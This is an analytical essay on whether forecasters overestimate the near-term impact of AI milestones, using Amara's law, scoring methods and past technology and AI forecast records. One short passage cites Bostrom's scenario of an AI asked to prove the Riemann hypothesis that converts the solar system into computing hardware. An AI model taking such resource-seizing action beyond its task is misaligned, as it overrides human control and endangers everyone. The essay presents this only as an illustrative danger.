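# Do Forecasters Overestimate the Near-Term Impact of AI Milestones?

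## What the question asks and how an impact forecast is scored

An AI milestone is a single achievement with a date, such as a record test score, a contest victory or the solution of a famous problem. People base much of what they expect from AI on milestones, and a new one usually prompts predictions about what will follow and how soon. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected frequency. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that by the next day independent mathematicians had run the proof through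 several checking programs and found every step valid.

The predictions came just as fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate on AI safety, compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted his full text, in which he worried that the methods might generalise to "an extinction-level threat, within the unpredictably immediate future". Alpöge wrote of a dawn across science. A day after the announcement, Romero (2026) defended the title claim of *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, but conceded that the proof had little immediate use because mathematicians had assumed the hypothesis for decades. Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the result would arguably not change many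 people's lives at all.

Predictions like these, which range from extinction to a minor improvement in number theory, are impact forecasts. They predict what a technology will change outside the test itself, in revenue, jobs, output or risk. The main question is whether such forecasts, taken over many milestones, overestimate the short-run impact. A related question is whether people who expect too much of the one famous event expect too little of the many smaller advances around it. For example, a month before the Riemann proof, OpenAI had released 706 significant mathematical results at once, by Williams's count, and few of them can have received their own headlines.

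The companion question matters most for what economists call general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. If AI is a general-purpose technology, much of its effect will come through later inventions and reorganised firms, and that effect will be hard to credit to any one milestone.

### Amara's law

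People have suspected for decades that forecasters err in this way. The best-known version of the idea is Amara's law, named after Roy Amara (1925–2007), an engineer and longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008) gives it as "We tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and ..."

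The date when Amara first stated his law is uncertain. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* gives the year as 1978. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, could not establish the date or the context, but reported that colleagues believed Amara had been making the point since some time in the 1960s or 1970s. Even the institute's staff disagreed about the exact wording, according to a staff member's email reposted in Atkins's *Amara's law* (2001).

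The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider published a similar sentence earlier, in *Libraries of the Future* (1965), which Futility Closet quotes alongside Amara. He wrote that people expect to get too much done in a single year and too little in "five or ten years". He called this "a modern maxim", so it was presumably already in use.

The two sayings are similar but make different claims. Licklider's is about what people can get done within specific intervals, while Amara's is about the effect of a technology and specifies no intervals. One could easily be true and the other false. For example, AI developers might reach their milestones sooner than anyone expected, but the consequences might arrive later than expected.

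Neither man was reporting a measurement. Amara's law began as advice from a professional forecaster, and it is very hard to refute because it does not define the length of the "short run". A defender can count every early disappointment as evidence for the first half and every late success as evidence for the second, and can say of a technology that never amounts to much that its long run has yet to come. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the economics of the saying, traces both halves to a single habit of looking at the technology and overlooking the economy that has to absorb it. That may be a good explanation, but it assumes that the pattern exists. Testing the pattern requires forecasts written down beforehand, with a quantity and a date.

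### Date, size and delay

A forecast of an AI milestone's impact can be wrong about when the milestone will happen, how large its effect will be, or how long the effect will take to appear.

Forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved later than it was. Just before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was around 2035, and as recently as July it was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz, who reported those figures, added that many users there do not keep their entries current, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that a proof would come around 2050. Williams also cites a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in past tournaments, who gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. (The Millennium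 problems are seven questions, Riemann among them, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.) Some of the panel came from a geopolitical forecasting contest called IARPA ACE, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Size and delay are harder to tell apart, as digital music shows. MP3 compression let people send songs over a network, but the first years brought Napster, lawsuits and falling revenue. Digitopoly acknowledges that it would have been reasonable then to call the technology's impact exaggerated. Two decades later, streaming had changed how people make, find and pay for music. A forecaster who predicted that change could have been right about its size and wrong only about the delay.

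One identity ties the parts together:

**expected impact by a date = probability of the milestone by that date × conditional impact**

Conditional impact is the effect a forecaster expects by the deadline if the milestone has happened. The identity holds as long as "impact" counts only effects the milestone causes; effects that would have happened anyway need a separate term. Conditional impact already includes the delay, because a milestone reached a month before the deadline has had only a month to produce effects.

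Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by a certain date and expects an effect of 20 units by then if it does, where a unit could be a billion dollars or a thousand jobs. The expected impact is 0.10 × 20 = 2 units. If the milestone arrives and its effect is 2 units, the expected impact matches the outcome exactly, but both parts of the forecast were off by a factor of ten. The forecaster gave a 10% chance to something that happened and expected ten times the effect it had.

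A single case cannot show that the 10% was too low, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Showing that would take a run of such events. The estimate of 20 units becomes a problem as soon as the milestone is reached. Before then, the low probability offset the inflated effect in the overall forecast. Afterwards the probability is 1, and a forecaster who has changed nothing else now expects 20 units when the actual effect will be 2. So the same person can underestimate AI progress for years and then overestimate its impact once the milestone arrives. Forecasts made after a milestone are the cleanest test of impact because the date is no longer uncertain.

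If the effect keeps growing and reaches 20 units three years after the deadline, the forecaster was right about its size but wrong about how long it would take. A score taken only at the deadline would still show a tenfold overestimate. Only scoring at several dates can distinguish an error in timing from an error in size, so forecasts about recent milestones can't be fully scored yet.

### Systematic error

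One bad forecast is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Their systematic error is the average of forecast minus outcome across many cases, with positive and negative signs kept. If that average is clearly above zero, the forecasters overestimate.

Systematic overestimation differs from inaccuracy. Suppose four milestones each have an effect of 10 units. A forecaster who predicted 12, 13, 13 and 14 overestimated every time, with a mean error of +3. Another who predicted 2, 4, 16 and 18 has a mean error of zero but misses by 7 units on average, and is much less useful. Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which the ranges around forecasts are too narrow. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time is overconfident, whether the outcomes fall above or below the ranges.

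The choice of scale can also determine whether forecasters appear to overestimate. Suppose a forecaster predicts 20 units when the outcome is 2, then predicts 1 when the outcome is 10. The differences are +18 and −9, for an average overestimate of 4.5. In ratios, the first forecast was ten times too high and the second ten times too low, so the errors cancel. Ratios are usually the fairer measure because the effects of technology range over several orders of magnitude, but differences may be more useful to an investor or a government that cares most about a few huge misses.

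Pooling results across subjects can also hide a systematic error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* found that superforecasters and subject experts in a tournament on long-term risks did about equally well on 38 questions, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Averaging the two errors would partly cancel them out.

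Impact bias is a systematic tendency to predict larger or earlier effects from an event than occur. The term comes from psychology, where Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson used it to describe how people expect a good or bad event to affect their happiness more strongly, and for longer, than it does. Gilbert and Wilson could compare each person's prediction with what that person later reported feeling. An AI milestone has one set of consequences, which depends on what many other people do, and all its forecasters are predicting that same set. A thousand forecasts about the Riemann proof are therefore closer to one observation than to a thousand. Evidence that people overestimate how events will affect their own feelings also does not establish that they overestimate the effects of technology.

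### Why the scoring is hard

Most public claims about AI are too vague to score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the whole debate as full of bold claims and counterclaims but rarely producing a forecast that could turn out false. A claim like "changes everything" gives no date or quantity, and neither does the summary line of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), which says "some wonder" whether the proof marks the beginning of superintelligence.

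By contrast, the median expert on Tetlock and Karger's panel of 339 made a forecast that can be checked: AI would assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. The Riemann proof did prompt at least one comparably precise forecast within days, when prediction-market odds that someone would settle P versus NP, another great open problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought the earlier odds had been too low. But those odds were for a further milestone, not for the effect of either proof outside mathematics.

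The result also depends on which forecasts are counted. Failed predictions are more likely to be repeated than dull, accurate ones. Mowshowitz, for example, reproduced an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. People will seem to overestimate technology if the collection consists of failed boasts, and to underestimate it if it consists of failed dismissals. Looking only at milestones that arrived also biases the result, because every probability below 100% then looks too low. A fair test fixes the list of forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes and includes the milestones that never arrived.

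Whether an achievement counts as a milestone also depends on how the milestone was defined. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal; its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude and released computer code, so his proof does not count. Tetlock and Karger's panel was asked a looser question, whether AI would solve or substantially assist in solving such a problem by 2040, and the median expert gave it 60%. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 had already met that standard. The Clay institute faces a similar difficulty. Its president told the BBC that the prize rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided whether to pay (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

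The conditional impact can also shift in a subtler way. In March 2026 Tao explained that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Anyone who expected a proof to have a large impact was probably picturing one that people could read and learn from. The proof has been verified, but nobody fully understands it yet. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and Williams judged it impossible to say so far whether the proof contains ideas that carry over to other areas. Forecasters who assumed that a proof would bring the insights expected of it were making a second forecast without noticing, and that forecast is still unresolved.

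An impact forecast may have no outcome to score against, even when the forecast and the milestone are clear. Most regular measurement of AI uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited a sample of the public record up to August 2026. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results it counted, 62 were benchmark scores and four were field experiments, the kind of study that can show what AI does to people's work. Costa warns that the sample is not a census, but the imbalance is large and makes milestones far easier to check than their effects.

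The benchmarks themselves change. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with 50% success. After METR revised its test, Costa compared the scores of the seven systems measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (plausible range just over 2 to 2.6). A forecast that names a threshold but not a version could therefore come true on different dates depending on which version is used.

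The last difficulty is that forecasts come in different kinds. The 18% of work hours is a median, so half the experts on the panel expected more and half expected less. Over many questions, outcomes should fall above a well-calibrated median about as often as below it. A median also differs from the expected impact in the identity above. The forecaster who gave a 10% chance of 20 units has an expected impact of 2 but a median of zero, because the forecast gives a 90% chance of no impact. It would be a mistake to compare that median with an outcome of 2 and conclude that the forecaster underestimated the impact.

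A scenario describes one possible course of events, and it can be scored as a forecast only if its author says how likely it is. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI agent that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware. The hypothesis has now been proved without this happening, but that doesn't count as a failed forecast, because Bostrom was illustrating a danger and gave the story no probability.

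Promotional claims may not match what anyone privately expects, because a company raising money or a writer who needs a headline has reason to name the largest effect that sounds believable. These claims are worth recording separately, since investors and governments act on them. But a scorer who averages them with expert medians will find an upward bias even if every expert was perfectly calibrated.

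## How past technology forecasts turned out

It is hard to tell which way forecasters erred about older technologies, even though most of their forecasts have passed their deadlines. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead to find out how far a grant-making foundation could rely on such forecasts, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from these exercises.

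Many past technology forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters that year also expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but set no standard of reliability. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much more useful. The actual level was about 370, so the forecast was about 10 parts per million too high.

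Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most exercises also lacked a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Without one, a high hit rate may only mean that the forecaster picked easy questions.

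Another problem for testing Amara's law is that most old predictions have the form "technology X will exist by year Y", which fails only when the forecaster expected too much. A technology that arrived without anyone predicting it never appears in a list of such predictions. The list's hit rate therefore counts only overestimates as errors, unless the evaluator also records dates or quantities.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

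The best-known list of this kind is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They named a hundred innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the innovations after the century ended.

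*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright assessed the forecasts. Eight panelists independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 5 meant "What were they thinking?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met this threshold. The best-rated forecasts included direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation lasting months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

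Kahn and Wiener indicated how many of their hundred innovations they expected, so the 45% hit rate is evidence of whether they expected too many or too few. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred to come true. He concedes that the passage is ambiguous, but a second list in the book supports his reading. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so each of the hundred likelier innovations should have had a better chance than that. On this reading, Kahn and Wiener expected roughly twice as many innovations to arrive as did.

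The economist John Kay, looking back at the same book, came to a similar view. He wrote that someone who projected the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicine and daily life would have expected far more change than followed, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. Albright found a similar divide, with about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications correct, against less than half in other fields. He suggested that computing capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967, and costs falling, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

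These results fit Amara's law poorly, because outside electronics the forecasters expected too much even over 33 years, which is a long run by most standards.

The panel mostly judged whether a technology had arrived. Some items concerned use, like the one about computers in business, but none required measuring what that use had changed. Kay notes that automated grocery stores are technically feasible "but we don't want them", so a forecaster who correctly predicted the technology could still have been entirely wrong about how people would shop.

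### Early, late or never

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) recorded whether and when predicted events happened. The study grew out of a project for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project first checked 310 forecasts. Analysts then extended it by extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, of which they could check 1,055 against later evidence.

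Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts could miss by more years and still count as successes.

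In the evaluation of older technology forecasts that gives the most direct evidence on short-run timing, forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait for an event as to underestimate it. This result does not support the first half of Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run.

The balanced result from Fye and colleagues may understate over-optimism if they compared dates only for events that had occurred. An event that has never happened has no actual date to compare with the forecast, so this method would leave out the most over-optimistic forecasts. Suppose ten technologies were all due in 2010, and three arrived early, three arrived late and four never arrived. The errors balance among the six that arrived, but the forecasters were too optimistic about seven of the ten.

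Fye's team also found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while forecasts based on quantitative trends were the most accurate on timing. So experts may know which technologies are coming without knowing when. New Space Economy separates technical feasibility from demonstration, deployment, commercial adoption and economic effect, and warns that a forecast can be right at one stage and wrong at the next. Fye's team studied nine attributes, including method, time horizon and type of technology, but not the size of a technology's effect.

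Kott and Perconti (2018), two US Army researchers, reported a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the weapons of 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communication and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies such as guns and armour averaged 0.65.

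Different scoring rules could explain much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and Fye's 14%. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. If a 1995 forecast predicted a technology for 2020 and it went on sale in 2005, they would count the forecast as a success. Fye would count it as a failure, because the technology arrived 15 years early and Fye's rule allows an error of only seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also turned hedged statements ("it is possible, if…") into definite predictions, and they published two years before the deadline, so some of the misses may since have become hits.

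Their score barely shows whether forecasters tend to be too bold or too cautious, because nearly all of the 81 statements could fail only by being too bold. The exceptions were a few negative predictions, such as one that laser weapons would not be available, which could fail by being too cautious. Kott and Perconti say that perhaps their most profound limitation is that they did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted.

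They deliberately left out effects because an army may not field a weapon until it has a war to use it in, so the weapon's impact depends on politics as much as on engineering. They also recommend that evaluators in general score readiness, because scoring adoption or impact "unduly conflates" a technology's maturity with market conditions. That is sensible advice for a research manager, but a forecast of impact has to get market conditions right too.

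Kott and Perconti mention one project that scored forecasts of adoption. TechCast, a long-running forecasting service, predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its validation studies found an average variance of "+3/-1 years" at a ten-year horizon. The range is lopsided, but without a definition of the plus and minus signs, it is unclear whether adoption tended to come earlier or later than predicted.

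### Early dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have a reputation for absurd optimism. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950, using the midpoint of any range and the median answer of any survey. The predictions most often put AI 16–25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala said that no one can estimate when the Riemann hypothesis will be solved, and they saw little sign that the predictors knew more about when AI would arrive. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

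The finding that experts' predictions are no different from anyone else's rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether people were experts, when it recorded how they had arrived at their predictions. Both agreed that they had made the error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by type of predictor. Among predictions from researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% fell 10–25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The predictions still clustered after the correction, but they no longer supported the finding about experts.

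In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions of human-level AI that had already failed. All 15 were too early, but no prediction could yet have been shown to be too late, because that would have required human-level AI to arrive before the predicted date.

People who publish predictions also differ from their colleagues. In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed researchers working in or near AI. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, one respondent expected adult-level AI within 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. Armstrong and Sotala's method counts the whole survey as a single data point, with the same weight as a book by one enthusiast.

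In 2015, Grace noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. But the 50-year predictions expired in 2022, when no system matched an adult across the board. Of the 63 respondents, 37 (59%) have now proved too early, while the other 26 have not yet been proved wrong. The typical researcher in 1972 was therefore too optimistic, though far less so than Simon.

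AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two plausible sources of a bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both could operate even if every forecaster reasoned well. These predictions all concern when a capability will arrive, so a forecaster could get the year right and still be wrong about the effect on employment or output.

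### Capabilities and their effects

One evaluation allows a rough comparison between forecasts of technology's capabilities and forecasts of its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb searched about a third of that non-fiction and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Arb also separated claims about what technology could do from claims about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

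Karnofsky gives totals for all predictions at least 30 years ahead and for the capability claims among them. Subtracting the second set of totals from the first gives the totals for claims about the economy and culture. The percentages below omit ambiguous cases.

| Author | Correct on capabilities | Correct on economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
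| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted the technology better than its consequences. The exact sizes of the gaps don't support strong conclusions, because Clarke made most of the predictions and the claims about society may have been harder to get right. Arb also had to assign time horizons to most predictions because the writers had given no clear dates.

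Scoring the effects also took some judgement. In 1964 Clarke predicted that by about 2000 a person could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked this as correct, and Karnofsky assumes that Clarke meant a business call. If Clarke meant that location would stop mattering to people's work, which is a claim about effects, the prediction would score much worse. The table also doesn't record whether wrong predictions, such as those about the economy, overestimated or underestimated change.

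Karnofsky concluded that the three writers did about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people making casual predictions. Dan Luu, a software engineer, was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), after working through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon's at 10%, and found several others' predictions too vague to score.

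Accuracy figures depend heavily on who does the grading. An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed he was 86% accurate, citing the same list that Luu scored at 7%. Karnofsky reports other assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

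According to Luu, the futurists' errors were overwhelmingly towards predicting too much change. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year annually, but it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Alvin Toffler expected people to colonise the ocean well before 2000. Dixon concluded from the falling price of phone lines that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

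The physicist Gerard O'Neill had studied the mistakes of earlier forecasters. He wrote that scientists tend to overestimate the chances of major breakthroughs and to underestimate "the effects of straightforward developments" within existing knowledge, which is close to the companion question about AI milestones. He also thought that earlier futurists had underestimated spaceflight, so in 1981 he predicted many space colonies by about 2010. He may have been right about his predecessors, but in correcting for their error he overestimated spaceflight by more than they had underestimated it.

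For comparison, Luu chose a few better forecasters from memory, and acknowledges that this introduces bias. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, whose nine predictions from 2004 mostly looked 5–10 years ahead. Luu scored his accuracy at about 50% and found that the areas he wrote about had changed only a little more slowly than he expected. Another was the economist Bryan Caplan, who won all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. His record shows that rash claims tend to fail, although he chose which ones to bet against.

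### The hype cycle and the technologies that survive

Many people know Amara's law through the "hype cycle", a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published charts of since 1995. On this curve, expectations for a new technology climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise gradually to a plateau of productive use. If most technologies follow it, forecasters expect too much too soon at the peak and too little in the trough.

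Few technologies on Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies follow the hype cycle from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that, of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year and only a handful moved recognisably through the stages. He also found that Gartner had failed to spot many of the period's most important technologies early, and a hit rate doesn't count such omissions. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

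These counts are imperfect because Gartner's staff decide where each technology sits on the curve and when to drop it, so a disappearance may reflect a change of name or of editorial interest. They are still enough to reject the curve as a general rule, since some technologies spread without a crash and many never recover from one.

Leaving out the technologies that never recover can make it seem that people underestimate technology in the long run, which is the long-run half of Amara's law. Suppose ten technologies each have a 10% chance of producing an effect of 100 units within 30 years, and otherwise produce nothing. A calibrated forecaster expects 10 units from each, or 100 in total. If one succeeds, the total forecast is exactly right. But a historian who writes only about the success will see that the forecaster expected 10 units from a technology that produced 100, and will conclude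 that people underestimate long-run effects.

People tell the story of digital music, the example in Digitopoly's column, because the technology eventually transformed the industry. Nobody cites human hibernation or nuclear mining, both on Kahn and Wiener's list, as examples of Amara's law.

### Solar power, where forecasters expected too little

The clearest underestimates are for solar power, where projections can be compared with yearly figures. Through the 2010s, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed yearly installations of solar panels levelling off or growing slowly. Actual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 100 in 2019. The agency has answered critics by saying that its scenarios show the effects of current or announced policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair objection to scoring them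 as probabilities, but many readers used them as forecasts when planning, and they were repeatedly too low.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured interviews with experts. Others came from simple statistical models that assumed costs fall by a steady percentage each year (a form of Moore's law) or with each doubling of total production (Wright's law). The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

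Wright's law helps explain how such errors can grow. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, one doubling leaves the cost at 80% of the original, and three leave it at 0.8³, or about 51%. A forecaster who expects one doubling when there are three will badly overestimate the cost, even with the correct learning rate. Cheaper panels then attract more buyers, which leads production to double again.

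These forecasts underestimated progress over roughly a decade or less, the period when Amara's law predicts overestimation. They also concerned deployment and cost, which are closer to economic effects than a prototype is. But solar is a famous success, and technologies with long cost records are mostly ones that reached the market, so survivorship bias could have skewed these comparisons as well. Forecasters in the 2022 existential-risk tournament, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology.

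### The direction of short-run error

These records don't establish a general tendency to overestimate technology in the short run. In the broadest sample with dates, from Fye and colleagues, forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, though events that never happened leave some doubt about that balance. Solar forecasts were too low. The strongest evidence of overestimation comes from professional futurists and from people who published dates for human-level AI, and both groups had reasons to be bolder than the average forecaster. The best-documented overestimate, Kahn and Wiener's, was for 33 years ahead rather than the near term.

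There is much less evidence on how well people forecast a technology's effects. Arb's figures suggest that people predict consequences less accurately than capabilities, but they don't show whether people expect too much or too little. TechCast scored adoption, and solar forecasts can be checked against deployment, but neither measures what a technology did to output, jobs or risk. These forecasters were also predicting technologies that did not yet exist or had barely spread. Hardly any were asked, just after a famous achievement, what it would change over the next few years, which is the forecast people make when an AI system passes a milestone.

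## How forecasts about AI have scored so far

Recent forecasts about AI are easier to score than most older ones. Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts with probabilities and deadlines and then published the results. A few have asked the same people about both AI's test scores and its effects. Most results so far concern dates and scores, and on these, forecasters have usually expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

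In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares this estimate with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, which came almost three decades earlier. By contrast, most of the researchers Michie surveyed in 1972 had expected human-level AI too soon.

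### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and argued over their differences. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that did happen:

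| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, or about one in 43, so they missed badly, and the experts missed by less. But the four results together are not much stronger evidence than one of them alone, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to misjudge all four.

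Both groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

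Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. The institute notes that the questions favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

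In AI the harder problem was deciding which trend to extend. Todd, who sits on a later expert panel, says progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how a steady trend appears in test scores. If scores double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who keeps adding two points will soon predict scores that are far too low.

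The tournament's results so far do not support using accuracy on short-run questions to decide whose views on larger consequences to believe. The correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk was close to zero for every risk the institute examined.

### The expert panel

Tetlock and Karger's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, asks its members new questions every month. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers also ask the same questions of about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. For many quantities, each person gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a scorer can check the ranges as well as the medians. The experts disagree a great deal. Tetlock and Karger attribute 51% of the variation in the forecasts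 to differences between panelists and the rest to each panelist's own uncertainty.

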